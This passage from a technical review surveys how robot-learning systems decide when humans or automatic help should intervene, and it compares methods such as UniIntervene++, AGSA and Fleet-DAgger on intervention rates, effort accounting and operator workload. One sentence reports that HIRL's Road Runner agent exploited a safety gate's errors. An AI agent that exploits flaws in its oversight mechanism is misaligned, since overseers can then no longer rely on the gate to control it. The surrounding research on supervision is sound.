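Stalled robot policies often don't recover on their own. In *CoachSI* (2026), two policies could carry out the individual subtasks of long tasks but got stuck between them. From a stalled state, 97% of continuations made no further progress within 320 steps. Replacing the general instruction with one that named the next subtask made the robots 4.6 times as likely to complete it. When a policy already has the necessary skill, an override sometimes needs to change only the instruction.

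Gates that look for surprising events also miss stalls. *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (2026) studied robots that got stuck while passing from one skill to the next. A robot that stands still produces nearly identical images, which are easy to predict, so a gate based on prediction errors treats the stall as normal. The paper's trigger instead tracks the slope of estimated progress over eight samples and fires after three low readings in a row. On recorded attempts, it caught 95% of stalls and raised false alarms in 7% of cases.

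### The human data needed beforehand

None of these systems starts without human work, and the human intervention rate doesn't count what people did before training.

| Method | Prepared before training | Human work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL | 6,000 to 20,000 recorded steps per task, including violations | Dealing with violations that still happen |
| FARL | Demonstrations of the task, of recoveries and of failures, which take 30 to 60 minutes per real task | Putting remaining failures right |
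| UniIntervene | Recorded successes and failures for the value function, the memory and the recovery policy | Takeovers in cases that recovery can't resolve |
| AutoSERL | One demonstration with two marked points | Labelling the rewards by hand |

UniIntervene doesn't need people to mark when to intervene, because programs derive those moments and the recovery goals from the values. But it still needs recordings. Deng and colleagues describe the memory as built from past intervention episodes, which suggests that part of it came from earlier runs with human corrections. Making such corrections for a new task could offset some of the human effort saved.

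The two kinds of gate also differ in how hard their data is to collect. An untrained agent stalls often and harmlessly, but a danger gate needs examples of the events it is meant to prevent. For FARL, researchers steered a real robot into failures by remote control, which is acceptable with a ball or a cheap object but not with a car near pedestrians.

Recordings made before training can't cover every failure the agent reaches as its behavior changes. In a later test by Lin and colleagues, a person still controlled the robot for 19% of the steps with UniIntervene and 14% with AutoSERL, compared with less than 1% for a gate that kept learning.

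## Gates that keep learning as the agent improves

A gate that stops learning becomes less suitable as the agent improves. The agent reaches states that the gate's recordings don't cover, where it may even exploit the gate's errors, as HIRL's Road Runner agent did. In familiar states, the agent becomes competent, so help that once prevented a failure now deprives it of practice.

### How a frozen gate goes out of date

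In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) replayed 434 recorded runs of four robot policies to measure how much accuracy a frozen failure monitor loses when the task and policy change. The monitor gives each run a risk score, and its accuracy is the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful run of the same task, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The frozen monitor averaged 0.62 on the task it had learned from and 0.54 after the robot switched to another task and another version of its policy. A monitor that refitted its last layer after every run, using only whether the run had succeeded, reached 0.66 after the switch.

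Continued learning helped only after a delay, and it made the monitor worse on the original task. In the first ten runs after a switch, the updated and frozen monitors both scored 0.53. In runs 21 to 30, the updated one scored 0.71 and the frozen one 0.51. On the original task, where nothing had changed, the updated monitor scored 0.56 and the frozen one 0.62. The switch also changed the task and policy at the same time, which is more abrupt than the gradual improvement of a single agent. For one of the four policies, the frozen monitor was no less accurate after the switch than before.

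Help can also last too long, as it did for AutoSERL's drawer agent, or end too soon. Liu and colleagues found that this agent learned less well when corrections ended after a successful episode with fewer than 50 interventions, rather than fewer than ten, probably because it lost guidance too early. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) describes a more gradual rule, in which a large pretrained robot policy guides a new agent. The system queries this policy less often as the agent's reward improves, then stops permanently. Neither rule brings the help back if the agent later gets worse.

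Other systems update the gate between rounds of training. In Tang and Zhi's *AutoIntervene* (2026), the gate compares a robot's proposed movements with a memory of successful attempts. After each round, the system retrains the robot on the new corrections, rebuilds the memory and recalculates the thresholds. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) retrained a failure classifier after each round on the moments just before people stepped in. On a real coffee-pod packing task, the robot and its human helper together succeeded in 83.5% of attempts in the second round and 92.5% in the third, compared with 50.9% and 57.5% for ThriftyDAgger. However, a person had to watch the whole first round, and in both systems the gate doesn't change during a round. Both systems train their robots by imitation, without a reward.

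### Dividing control in two stages

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) trained a gate and an agent together, first on recorded human driving and then in live driving. They wanted the agent and the human to work together permanently, so they evaluated the two as a team.

At every step, the gate compares the expected total cost of giving control to each of them:

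cost of choosing the agent = c_agent + Σ agent(a | s) · q(s, a)  
cost of choosing the human = c_human + Σ human(a | s) · q(s, a)

The sums run over all actions a, and q(s, a) is the expected cost from action a onwards. The charges c_agent and c_human let the designer favour the agent or the human. Suppose the sums are 3.0 for the agent and 3.5 for the human. Without charges, the gate chooses the agent because its total is lower. If c_agent is 1 and c_human is 0, the agent's total rises to 4.0 and the gate chooses the human.

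The offline stage uses 60,000 episodes in which the human drove alone. The gate needs to know what would happen if the two shared control, so training gives each recorded action a weight:

weight = probability under shared control / probability under the human alone

If the human turned left with probability 0.3 and the shared policy would do so with probability 0.6, the weight is 2. This weighting works only for actions the human sometimes takes. It also can't account for how switching control affects the human, because nobody switched control in the recordings.

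In the online stage, the gate switches control and learns from the results. It usually picks the option with the lower expected penalty but occasionally picks at random, so it keeps getting evidence about both options.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated three-lane road divided into squares. Driving onto grass carried a penalty of 2, onto a stone 4, and into a square with a car 10. A program that looked only one step ahead and overlooked certain obstacles stood in for the human.

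| Scenario | The human overlooks | The agent overlooks | Charge for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have weaknesses | Cars | Grass | None |
| The human wants to keep control | Cars | Nothing | 1 for the agent |
| Switching distracts the human | Grass, and cars at the moment of taking over | Stones | 1 for the human |

In the first two scenarios, the partnership had lower costs than either party alone. The agent drove for about 45% of the steps in the first and 25% in the second, where the gate called it mainly to avoid danger.

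The third scenario tests adaptation. Straitouri and colleagues compared their method with a version whose agent stopped learning after the offline stage. In one example, the version with the fixed agent handed control to the human to avoid a stone, and the human, distracted by the switch, drove into the square with a car. The full method kept the agent in control. It also had lower costs across the test episodes, whereas the two versions performed about equally in the other scenarios.

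In this comparison, one version froze the agent, but the gate kept learning in both. The result therefore shows that an agent should adapt to how people behave when control switches, but it doesn't measure the harm from freezing the gate.

### Giving human corrections less weight

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, built a gate that controls learning instead of action. A person still watches the robot and decides when to take over. The gate, β(s), is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how strongly the human correction in state s influences the agent. The agent learns from the task reward as usual and also minimises

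β(s) · ( ‖a − human action‖ − ‖a − rejected action‖ )

where a is the action it would choose now. A high β pulls the agent towards the human action and away from the one the person rejected.

In states where a person intervened, training moves β towards

1 / (1 + exp(−A)), with A = Q(s, human action) − Q(s, agent's current action)

If the human's action has a value of 0.8 and the agent's has a value of 0.2, the target is 0.65. The target falls to 0.5 when the two actions are equally good, and below 0.5 when the agent's is better. A correction recorded early in training therefore loses influence as the agent catches up. In states recorded while the agent was driving the robot, a separate term pushes β towards 0.

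This makes the fading weaker than it sounds. Apart from a bonus for varied actions, the only reward is 1 for success, so values lie between 0 and 1 and the target lies between 0.27 and 0.73. An agent that fully matches the person still learns from the correction at half strength.

Mo and colleagues trained a real robot arm on three tasks. Their agents rang a bell in 100% of test attempts, pushed a ball to its target in 70% and moved a sandbag in 68%. HIL-SERL reached 98%, 36% and 16%, and SiLRI, which also limits the influence of poor corrections, reached 100%, 46% and 66%.

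On the bell task, fixing β at 0.5 everywhere reduced success from 100% to 76%. When β could vary and only its target in corrected states was fixed at 0.5, success stayed at 100%. However, the robot took 3.0 seconds per attempt instead of 2.4. The comparison between the two actions therefore made the agent faster but wasn't necessary for success on this task. Reducing β in states without corrections may have mattered more.

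The person took over less often as training went on, but had to watch throughout. Mo and colleagues' gate addresses outdated corrections, but the person still decides when to intervene.

### How UniIntervene++ chooses who acts

UniIntervene++, which Lin and colleagues published in October 2026, learns when to help the agent while the agent is training. It keeps HIL-SERL's learning algorithm and adds a gate with three options:

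- **The agent's policy** acts for a limited number of steps.
- **Trajectory correction** steers the arm towards a reachable point on a successful demonstration.
- **The task program**, which the researchers call CodePolicy, estimates where the objects are and combines ready-made movements, such as moving, gripping and holding.

The two kinds of help are available only when the system can find a suitable point or a workable plan. A person can override all three options for safety.

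Each option runs until it finishes, reaches its step limit or is stopped by a safety override. The gate then chooses again. It takes as input the current camera images, the options it chose recently and what happened during each, including how far the arm moved and what forces it met. A frozen copy of the agent's image encoder processes the images, so changes in the agent don't alter the gate's input.

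The gate estimates a value Q(x, o) for each option o in situation x and normally picks the available option with the highest value. When an option has run for k steps, the gate receives the reward

R = (discounted task reward over the k steps) − (charge for the option) − c · min(k / K, 1)

The agent's policy is free, while each kind of help has its own charge. The last term makes any long option more expensive, up to a maximum of c once it lasts K steps. Training then moves the value of the chosen option towards

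R + γᵏ · Q(x′, best available option)

where x′ is the situation at the end. The factor γᵏ replaces the usual γ because k steps have passed, so the gate can compare a short correction with a long program. If the attempt has ended, the second part is zero. To avoid overestimating values, one network picks the best next option and a slower copy of it supplies the value.

For example, suppose γ is 0.99, the penalty for trajectory correction is 0.05, and the penalty for a ten-step duration is 0.01. Early in training, ten steps of correction lead to a situation worth 0.80, while ten steps of the agent's policy lead to one worth 0.70. Neither brings an immediate reward. The discount factor over ten steps is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904.

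| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | −0.05 − 0.01 + 0.904 × 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Agent, early in training | −0.01 + 0.904 × 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Agent, later in training | −0.01 + 0.904 × 0.78 | 0.70 |

The gate chooses the correction at first. Once the agent can reach a situation worth 0.78, the penalties for using help make the gate switch to the agent, even though the correction would still lead to a slightly better situation.

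The gate learns to avoid unnecessary automatic help, but the formula has no penalty for human takeovers, so the reward doesn't directly encourage the gate to reduce them.

Steps taken under automatic help go into both of HIL-SERL's replay buffers, as human corrections do, so the agent learns from the help it receives. As the agent improves, its own attempts produce better results, which raise the gate's estimate of the value of letting the agent act.

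### Testing the agent without help

This cycle can stall if the task program works well from the start, because the gate keeps choosing it and the agent gets little practice. The gate also gets no new evidence about the agent, so its low estimate of the agent can persist after the agent has improved. The success of an assisted attempt doesn't show whether the agent would have succeeded alone. Jadhav and colleagues note a similar problem for failure monitors, since stopping an attempt hides its outcome.

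UniIntervene++ therefore reserves regular probe periods, during which only the agent's policy acts. The system measures how far the arm advances along the demonstrated path. The agent passes if

agent's progress ≥ η · demonstration's progress over the same stretch

and the arm never strays too far from the path. With η = 0.5, an agent would have to advance at least 5 cm where the demonstration advanced 10 cm. Counting only progress along the path prevents the agent from passing by moving in an irrelevant direction. Completing the task also counts as a pass.

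Probe periods get longer after several passes in a row and shorter if the agent strays from the path or triggers a safety override. The test result affects only the length of later probes, but the gate also learns from what happened during the probe, as it does whenever the agent's policy is used.

The test assumes that a competent agent stays near the demonstration. An agent that finds a very different route could fail the test even if its route is better, unless it finishes the task within the probe period.

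Probes are also easier to justify when the risk is stalled progress rather than danger. If an unassisted robot fails to fold a towel, it wastes a few minutes. Probing a car near pedestrians would require a person ready to take over, which would bring back the monitoring that the gate was meant to replace.

### Results on five robot tasks

Lin and colleagues compared UniIntervene++ with three other methods on a real robot arm. Each cell shows the trained agent's success rate over 60 test attempts, followed by the human intervention rate during training.

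| Task | HIL-SERL | AutoSERL | UniIntervene | UniIntervene++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer a ring | 83.33% / 39.15% | 53.33% / 17.07% | 85.00% / 25.32% | 88.33% / 0.30% |
| Insert a tube | 85.00% / 39.65% | 80.00% / 0.10% | 73.33% / 15.80% | 91.67% / 2.58% |
| Insert a USB plug | 90.00% / 51.68% | 88.33% / 3.91% | 90.00% / 9.90% | 96.67% / 0.96% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 85.00% / 63.11% | 80.00% / 16.80% | 90.00% / 10.90% | 86.67% / 0.01% |
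| Fold a towel | 75.00% / 76.57% | 66.67% / 33.55% | 80.00% / 32.30% | 85.00% / 0.00% |
| Average | 83.67% / 54.03% | 73.67% / 14.29% | 83.67% / 18.84% | 89.67% / 0.77% |

Human control is greatly reduced. A person controlled the arm for roughly 17 seconds of the shortest training run, which took 29 minutes for the USB plug, and roughly 24 seconds of the longest, which took 131 minutes for the ring. Most takeovers happened early, when the agent could still move into unsafe positions.

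The gain in success is smaller and less certain. UniIntervene++'s agents succeeded in 269 of 300 attempts, compared with 251 each for HIL-SERL's and UniIntervene's. Inserting the tube accounted for 11 of the 18 additional successes over UniIntervene. The overall difference is probably not due to chance in the test attempts alone, but the three evaluation runs per task don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers retrained the agents.

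AutoSERL did worse in these tests than in its own, where it reached 100%, but the two sets of tests had only the USB plug in common. In the ring task, AutoSERL could return the arm to the demonstrated path after a missed grasp, but it didn't reopen the gripper. The arm then carried out the rest of the transfer without the ring.

### Whether the researchers measured UniIntervene again

Some of UniIntervene's figures in this comparison match the ones that Deng and colleagues had published in June. Three tasks appear in both papers.

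| Task | UniIntervene, June | UniIntervene, October | HIL-SERL, June | HIL-SERL, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a tube | 70% / 15.8% | 73.33% / 15.80% | 60% / 30.2% | 85.00% / 39.65% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 90% / 10.9% | 90.00% / 10.90% | 85% / 30.5% | 85.00% / 63.11% |
| Fold a towel | 90% / 24.1% | 80.00% / 32.30% | 85% / 49.8% | 75.00% / 76.57% |

UniIntervene's human intervention rates for the tube and the whiteboard match the earlier rates to one decimal place. Two new training experiments would be unlikely to reproduce both, so Lin and colleagues probably reused the earlier rates, although they don't say so. They must have tested the tube agent again, because the earlier test had 20 attempts, which can't produce a result of 73.33%. The towel figures also changed.

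Reusing rates would make the comparison less fair, because HIL-SERL needed much more human control in October than in June. On the whiteboard task, its rate of human control doubled while its success rate stayed the same. The operator may have stepped in more readily, or the set-up may have been harder. UniIntervene might also have needed more human control under the October conditions, and its rates for the tube and whiteboard tasks would then be too low.

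The main result doesn't depend on these two tasks. On the other three, the average human intervention rate with UniIntervene was 22.5%, and the agent's average success rate was 85%. With UniIntervene++, these rates were 0.4% and 90%.

### The learned gate and the engineered help

Agents trained with UniIntervene++ received about as much help as those trained with HIL-SERL, but almost all of it came from software instead of a person. Software or a person controlled the robot for 56% of the training steps under UniIntervene++, while a person controlled it for 54% under HIL-SERL.

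Lin and colleagues show how control shifted over time only for the ring task, where it gradually returned to the agent. The agent's share of the steps rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%, as one would expect from a gate that adapts to the agent's competence.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, the researchers removed or replaced them one at a time on two tasks, keeping training time the same.

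| Version | Transfer a ring | Fold a towel |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic or human help | 0% | 0% |
| Without the task program | 0% | 0% |
| Without trajectory correction | 50% | 47% |
| Random choice with fixed odds | 75% | 80% |
| Full system | 88% | 85% |

The task program made the largest difference. Without it, the agent almost never completed a task during training and so had no rewards to learn from. The program adds human work before training, because someone has to provide a program and a way of locating the objects for each task.

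The version with random choice kept all three options and the probe periods, but throughout training it chose the agent with probability 0.3, trajectory correction with 0.5 and the task program with 0.2. Its agents reached 75% on the ring and 80% on the towel, close to the 83% and 75% that HIL-SERL achieved with a person correcting the robot. Compared with this version, learning when to use each option added 13 points on the ring and 5 on the towel, though 5 points would be three attempts in a test of 60.

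These figures suggest that most of the success came from the engineered help and a smaller part from the learned gate. They don't show how much the gate reduced human control, because Lin and colleagues give only success rates for the reduced versions. If random choice also needed almost no takeovers, the low human intervention rate would be due to the task program and the trajectory correction. The contribution of the probes is also unknown, because all the versions with a gate kept the probe periods.

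The comparison with UniIntervene leaves the same question open, because UniIntervene has a different override and no task program, as well as a frozen gate. A direct test would give UniIntervene++'s three options to a gate trained on earlier runs and then frozen. Jadhav and colleagues came closest by comparing the same monitor with and without further learning, but their monitor never took control of a robot.

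## How human effort is counted

Researchers count human effort in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which of two methods ranks higher. For example, UniIntervene++ has a human intervention rate of 0.77%, but that figure excludes the time someone had to stay nearby and the hours spent on demonstrations and task programs.

### One run, several scores

Suppose a robot arm practises a task in 50 attempts totalling 10,000 steps, which takes about 17 minutes at ten steps per second. A person watches throughout and takes over 25 times, for 20 steps each time. After every attempt, the person spends 10 seconds putting the objects back. The person also spends 30 minutes recording demonstrations beforehand and 15 minutes checking the finished agent afterwards.

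The person controls the arm for 500 of 10,000 steps, so the human intervention rate is 5%. Human involvement steps also include watching, so they come to all 10,000, or 100%. Now suppose a gate calls the person at the same 25 moments and nobody watches in between.

| Measure | Person watches | Gate calls the person | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps under human control | 500 (5%) | 500 (5%) | Watching and waiting |
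| Steps watched or controlled | 10,000 (100%) | 500 (5%) | Waiting on call, and work while the arm is idle |
| Requests for help | 0 | 25 | Watching, and the length of each takeover |
| Switches of control | 50 | 50 | Watching, and the length of each takeover |
| Time near the robot, with resets | 25 min | Up to 25 min | Work before and after the run |
| All human time | 70 min | Up to 70 min, plus building the gate | Differences in skill and strain |

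In the left column, the person steers for only 50 seconds of the 70 minutes. The gate's main benefit is that the person has to watch less. The intervention rate doesn't reflect this benefit because it is the same in both columns. The involvement count does, but it overstates the benefit if the person has to stay within reach in case the gate misses a danger.

A share of steps also doesn't show how often control switches. *I3L* (2026), which trains mobile robots through rounds of human corrections, therefore measures the number of takeovers, their share of the recording and their duration separately. If the person in the example took over 250 times for two steps each, the share and duration would stay the same, but the interruptions would increase tenfold. LazyDAgger's burden formula reflects this difference. If a switch counts as much as five actions, the burden is 750 with 25 takeovers and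 3,000 with 250.

### What the published figures count

For PVP, Cai and colleagues count every step the expert watches, but for AIM they count only the expert's actions. This puts the expert's involvement at 100% of training steps for PVP and 24% for AIM. If only actions counted for both, PVP's figure would be 19%, lower than AIM's. Read literally, the rule also excludes the steps in AIM's two warm-up drives that the expert watched without acting, which could matter in a budget of 2,000 steps.

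Xue and colleagues count the steps on which a person monitors or acts in the simulator, but their definition doesn't mention the time spent on verdicts and comparisons.

The time a person spends answering requests could cancel the saving. AGSA spares the person from watching 12,100 of the 20,000 training steps, which saves about 20 minutes at ten steps per second. With roughly 2,000 requests, that is 0.6 seconds per request. A person who needs longer than that to give both answers would spend less time watching the whole run. In HIRL's Pong experiment, a single judgement took 0.8 seconds on average. Xue and colleagues limited each experiment to 30 minutes and let participants pause the simulator, so step counts alone don't show how much time AGSA saved.

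Lin and colleagues count only the steps under human control. But UniIntervene++ also relies on a person as a safety backstop, and that person has to notice a danger before they can stop it. If someone watched throughout, human involvement was 100%, the same as with HIL-SERL.

Some papers report effort in minutes, which may cover the same steps even though it sounds more complete. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) trains a simulated assembly robot for three hours while an installer takes part in real time. To measure human effort, the paper converts only the takeover steps into minutes. It separately treats the total running time as a rough measure of the supervision burden.

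### Less steering, more of other work

To explain how takeovers can fall while total oversight rises, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* divides human work into three kinds:

- control effort, which is the work of taking over
- learning effort, which includes demonstrations, corrections and labels for success or failure
- assurance effort, which includes audits, calibration, approvals and the upkeep of automatic checks

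A gate reduces control effort but can add to the other two kinds. In the example, suppose a gate removes the 17 minutes of watching and all the takeovers, but requires 10 minutes of new labeling and a 15-minute audit for each run. The intervention rate would fall from 5% to zero, but the person would work eight minutes longer.

The review also recommends recording the purpose of each intervention. Otherwise, researchers can count the same takeover as a safety measure, as training data and as evidence about the robot's autonomy.

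In the largest experiment in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots learned to pack phones from their own successful attempts, and success rose from 79.2% to 98.3% without any new human demonstrations or corrections. The human intervention rate for this stage is zero, but operators still labelled every attempt as a success or failure, reset the scenes and repaired the robots. It also started from a policy that people had trained with demonstrations and then with HG-DAgger under constant supervision. The HG-DAgger stage had already raised average success across the paper's five tasks from 36.3% to 81.0%.

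The work of recording demonstrations is also easy to underestimate, because papers often give only the number or length of the demonstrations. *Zetta-RSR* (2026), which trains robots on a mixture of real and simulated data, reports the working time too. Two operators spent 64 person-hours recording 600 demonstrations, which contain 24 hours of robot movement. The rest of the time went into preparation, resets and breaks.

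With one of the two robot policies in the paper, an operator spent 6 hours supervising the collection of 600 real attempts under Zetta-RSR, 20% less than the 7.5 hours spent under a comparison method. Both methods also needed 32 person-hours of initial demonstrations. With these included, the totals are 38 and 39.5 hours, a reduction of 4%. Neither total includes the work of developing the system.

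Other published figures have similar gaps. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* gives the example of FIERCE, a robot-training method reported to use 300 attempts per condition on each real task. That number excludes calibration, evaluation, resets and interventions. Gao and colleagues warn that leaving out human effort makes a robot look more autonomous than it is. They propose a cost per successful task that includes failed attempts and a share of the cost of training.

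### When a gate pays for itself

Building a gate takes time once, and the gate then saves time on every training run. Let F be the hours of human work needed to build it, m the human hours per run without it, and r the human hours per run with it. After n runs, the totals are

without the gate: n · m  
with the gate: F + n · r

The two are equal when

n = F / (m − r)

Suppose a gate takes 12 hours to build and cuts human time from 2 hours per run to half an hour. It saves 1.5 hours per run, so it breaks even after 12 / 1.5 = 8 runs.

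| Runs | Human hours without the gate | Human hours with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 14 |
| 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 20 | 40 | 22 |

The result depends heavily on r, which has to include feedback, audits and standby time. If these raise r from 0.5 to 1.5 hours, the gate needs 24 runs to break even. If a person has to stay for the whole run for safety, r equals m and the gate never saves any hours, although the person may be able to do other work during the run.

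A gate also can't save more time than people would otherwise have spent. HIRL's Blocker for Space Invaders replaced hundreds of hours of watching, so it saved more time in the first run than it took to build. Robot arms now learn much faster. Most of HIL-SERL's tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, so a gate that took 12 hours to build would need at least five of the longer runs to make up that time, even if it removed all human work. As agents learn from less experience, there is less watching for a gate to replace, so a gate is harder to justify for a single task.

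Reuse therefore matters more. HIRL's Pong Blocker worked for several other agents without retraining, and every agent that uses a gate adds to n. But if a gate goes out of date after five runs and needs eight to make up for the human effort that went into it, it takes more effort than it saves. Retraining the gate and checking whether it still works add to that effort.

When several tasks need gates, the building time can be divided into a part shared by all tasks and a part repeated for each one. If 9 of the 12 hours go into shared software and 3 into each task's data, gates for four tasks would take 9 + 4 × 3 = 21 hours and break even after 14 runs, an average of 3.5 per task. Building the four gates separately would take 48 hours and require eight runs per task to break even.

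The published methods differ in how much human work each new task adds. Reward-DAgger used the same settings on four real tasks, so each new task added little work. UniIntervene++ needs a new program for each task. Its longest training run lasted 131 minutes, so if writing and testing a program took an eight-hour day, it would take at least four such runs to save that much human time.

The rule counts all hours equally, but engineers usually build gates and operators watch robots. If an hour of an engineer's time costs twice as much as an operator's, the 12 hours count as 24 and the gate in the first example needs 16 runs to recover its cost.

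### One person and many robots

When a gate frees a person from watching one robot, the person can help others. In the invented run, the arm was under human control 5% of the time, so one person could in theory serve 20 such arms. In practice, calls would overlap. If the arms need help independently of one another, two or more would need it at once 26% of the time.

Switching between robots lowers the limit further. Each arm requests help about once every 40 seconds and needs two seconds of steering. If the person also needs three seconds to understand the situation, each request takes five seconds, and one person can serve about eight arms. Resets lower the limit to only three arms, because each 20-second attempt requires 10 seconds of tidying up.

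Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied how to divide a few supervisors among many robots that share one policy. Their measure is the return on human effort:

return on human effort = (M / N) · total reward / (1 + total helping time)

M is the number of supervisors and N is the number of robots. In the experiments, a completed task gives a reward of 1. Helping time includes steering and resetting robots. Adding 1 to the helping time prevents division by zero when nobody helps.

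At each step, the system ranks the robots and assigns available supervisors to those at the top. The researchers' best rule gives top priority to robots that need a reset, followed by those whose policy is uncertain and those likely to fail soon. Early in training, however, the rule leaves failed robots idle so that supervisors can spend their time demonstrating.

In simulation, 10 supervisors oversaw 100 robots for 10,000 steps on each of three tasks. The best rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort of the alternatives. But the supervisors were trained networks rather than people, and the researchers assumed that supervisors always know what every robot is doing and can switch between robots instantly. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) adds that the method does not account for network delays, so it remains unclear how to guarantee timely help for a large fleet.

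When two people supervised four real robot arms pushing blocks, the same rule was only slightly better than the alternatives. Hoque and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a poorer guide with real people because they may choose any of several equally good pushes, which makes the policy look uncertain even though it needs no help. They also treated all supervisors as identical, but Zhou and Hong found in *Attune* (2026) that people's gaze patterns differ when they watch several robots.

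The return on human effort, like the intervention rate, doesn't count the time supervisors spend waiting for a call. The factor M / N makes this worse. If a fleet employs 20 supervisors instead of 10 and its total reward and total helping time stay the same, its score doubles. The measure is useful for comparing ways to assign a fixed staff, but not for deciding how many people a fleet needs.

More recent systems have put larger numbers of real robots under human supervision.

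| Experiment | Robots | Supervisors | Robots per supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoque and colleagues, simulation | 100 | 10 networks | 10 |
| Hoque and colleagues, real arms | 4 | 2 people | 2 |
| *Zetta-RSR* | 4 | 1 person | 4 |
| HELP | 12 | 2 people | 6 |

In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided the supervision of 12 robots between two specialists. One steers robots remotely when they need correction. The other walks among them, watches for trouble, calls for takeovers and resets the scenes. A model also predicts when a robot needs help, but a person still watches. The trained robots succeeded in 80 to 95% of attempts on four tasks and worked 1.7 to 4.2 times as fast as before.

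Zhai and colleagues define human efficiency as the improvement in success and speed per unit of human labour and time. It can rise without any reduction in supervision. For the same amount of human correction, speed gains were 1.2 to 3.4 times as large when training also used the productive parts of the robots' own attempts.

Adding robots can also shorten training without reducing human work. In *SOP* (2026), the success rate after 180 minutes was 80.5% with one robot and 92.5% with four. The four robots together worked four times as long as the single robot, so the comparison measures how fast the shared policy learns in elapsed time, not how many person-hours it needs.

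Human attention may eventually limit this kind of growth. When *Learning from Fleet Experience* trained fleets of different sizes with HG-DAgger, adding robots stopped helping on two tasks and reduced success on a third. The paper suggests that one reason may be people's limited capacity to monitor robots and intervene, and another may be changes in the data. Learning from the robots' own successes kept improving with fleet size, and success at packing phones rose from 86.7% with 16 robots to 98.3% with 96.

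Even without corrections, a fleet of 96 robots needs a considerable staff. A robot takes two to three minutes to pack a phone. If a person needs 30 seconds to label the attempt and empty the box, one operator can keep about six robots busy, so the fleet needs 16 operators. Someone also has to deal with breakdowns, which occurred about once every 22 minutes across the fleet.

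## What supervision is like for the operator

An hour of helping robots may leave one operator relaxed and another exhausted. Usability includes how much concentration and stress the work involves, how often it interrupts other tasks, how easily operators can control the robot, how much they trust its requests, and how ready they are to take over. Studies of robot learning have measured strain and interruptions, but most evidence on trust in alarms and readiness to take over comes from older studies of drivers and people monitoring equipment.

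### How researchers measure workload

The most common measure of operator workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. Its six scales are mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. *Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used the simplest version, Raw TLX, which averages the six scores. Each scale runs from 0 to 100, and lower is better on all six.

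An average can hide a change in the kind of strain on an operator, such as when a gate takes over the constant watching of a robot but often interrupts the operator.

| Scale | Constant watching | Frequent calls |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 10 |
| Time pressure | 30 | 60 |
| Performance | 30 | 30 |
| Effort | 70 | 40 |
| Frustration | 20 | 60 |
| Raw TLX | 40 | 40 |

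Operators can report a lower workload and still have to pay attention. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 people guided a swarm either by direct remote control or through an interface with ready-made movements. On a 21-point scale, they rated their workload at 11.87 with direct control and 9.66 with the ready-made movements. Even with the ready-made movements, they had to watch the shape of the swarm and decide when to switch commands.

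Measuring time on task cannot replace asking operators about their workload. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), people followed instructions to help robots recover. The paper notes that a short trial may only mean that the person failed early. Novices gave higher average ratings than experienced participants on all four workload scales shown.

### AGSA's questionnaire

Xue and colleagues wrote their own three questions for the students in their driving trial, who answered each on a scale from 1 to 5. The concentration question asked whether participants had to stay focused while training the agent. The anxiety question asked how stressful and tiring the training was, and listed possible causes such as swerving, unexpected behaviour and being unable to intervene in time. The last question asked whether the agent performed well with few safety violations.

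Each participant tried the methods in a random order. For methods where a person watches the agent, the researchers told participants to step in whenever it was in danger or in a situation it had not explored enough. Participants were paid, could pause or stop at any time, and could temporarily refuse a request from the gate. They rested at least three hours after each experiment.

The table gives averages and standard deviations, but the paper does not state the number of participants, so readers cannot calculate how precise the averages are.

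| Method | Concentration required | Anxiety | Performance of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGSA | 1.6 ± 0.7 | 2.0 ± 0.8 | 4.5 ± 0.7 |
| Gate that imitates takeover decisions | 2.0 ± 0.9 | 2.2 ± 0.7 | 1.9 ± 0.7 |
| PVP | 4.5 ± 0.5 | 3.5 ± 1.0 | 3.2 ± 0.8 |
| RLIF | 4.7 ± 0.5 | 4.3 ± 0.6 | 2.2 ± 0.6 |

The difference in concentration is large, but it follows partly from the instructions, since watching an agent requires concentration. The ratings also suggest that participants didn't keep watching anxiously when a gate was in charge, though they could have.

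Xue and colleagues attribute the lower anxiety to responsibility, since participants who only answer requests are not directly to blame for a crash. The other ratings fit this explanation, as bad driving seems to be stressful mainly for someone who has to stop it. Participants rated the agent with the imitating gate worst on performance, but training it caused them little anxiety. They rated RLIF's agent only slightly better, and training it, which required them to prevent every accident, caused the most anxiety.

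Participants felt calmer with the imitating gate than with PVP and RLIF, but it allowed about as many violations in training. The relief also had little to do with the quality of the trained agent. A gate that never called the operator would probably score best on concentration, and although the two gates put almost the same strain on participants, only AGSA's produced an agent that could complete any test drives.

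The performance ratings agree only roughly with the driving tests. Participants rated PVP's agent a full point above RLIF's, although RLIF's agent completed slightly more test drives and had fewer violations per drive. Participants had seen the agents during training, while they were correcting the driving themselves, whereas the agents drove the tests without human help.

None of the three questions covers the extra work that AGSA involves, which is giving verdicts and making comparisons. The researchers also did not ask whether participants understood the traffic situation when a request arrived.

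### Supervising robots while doing something else

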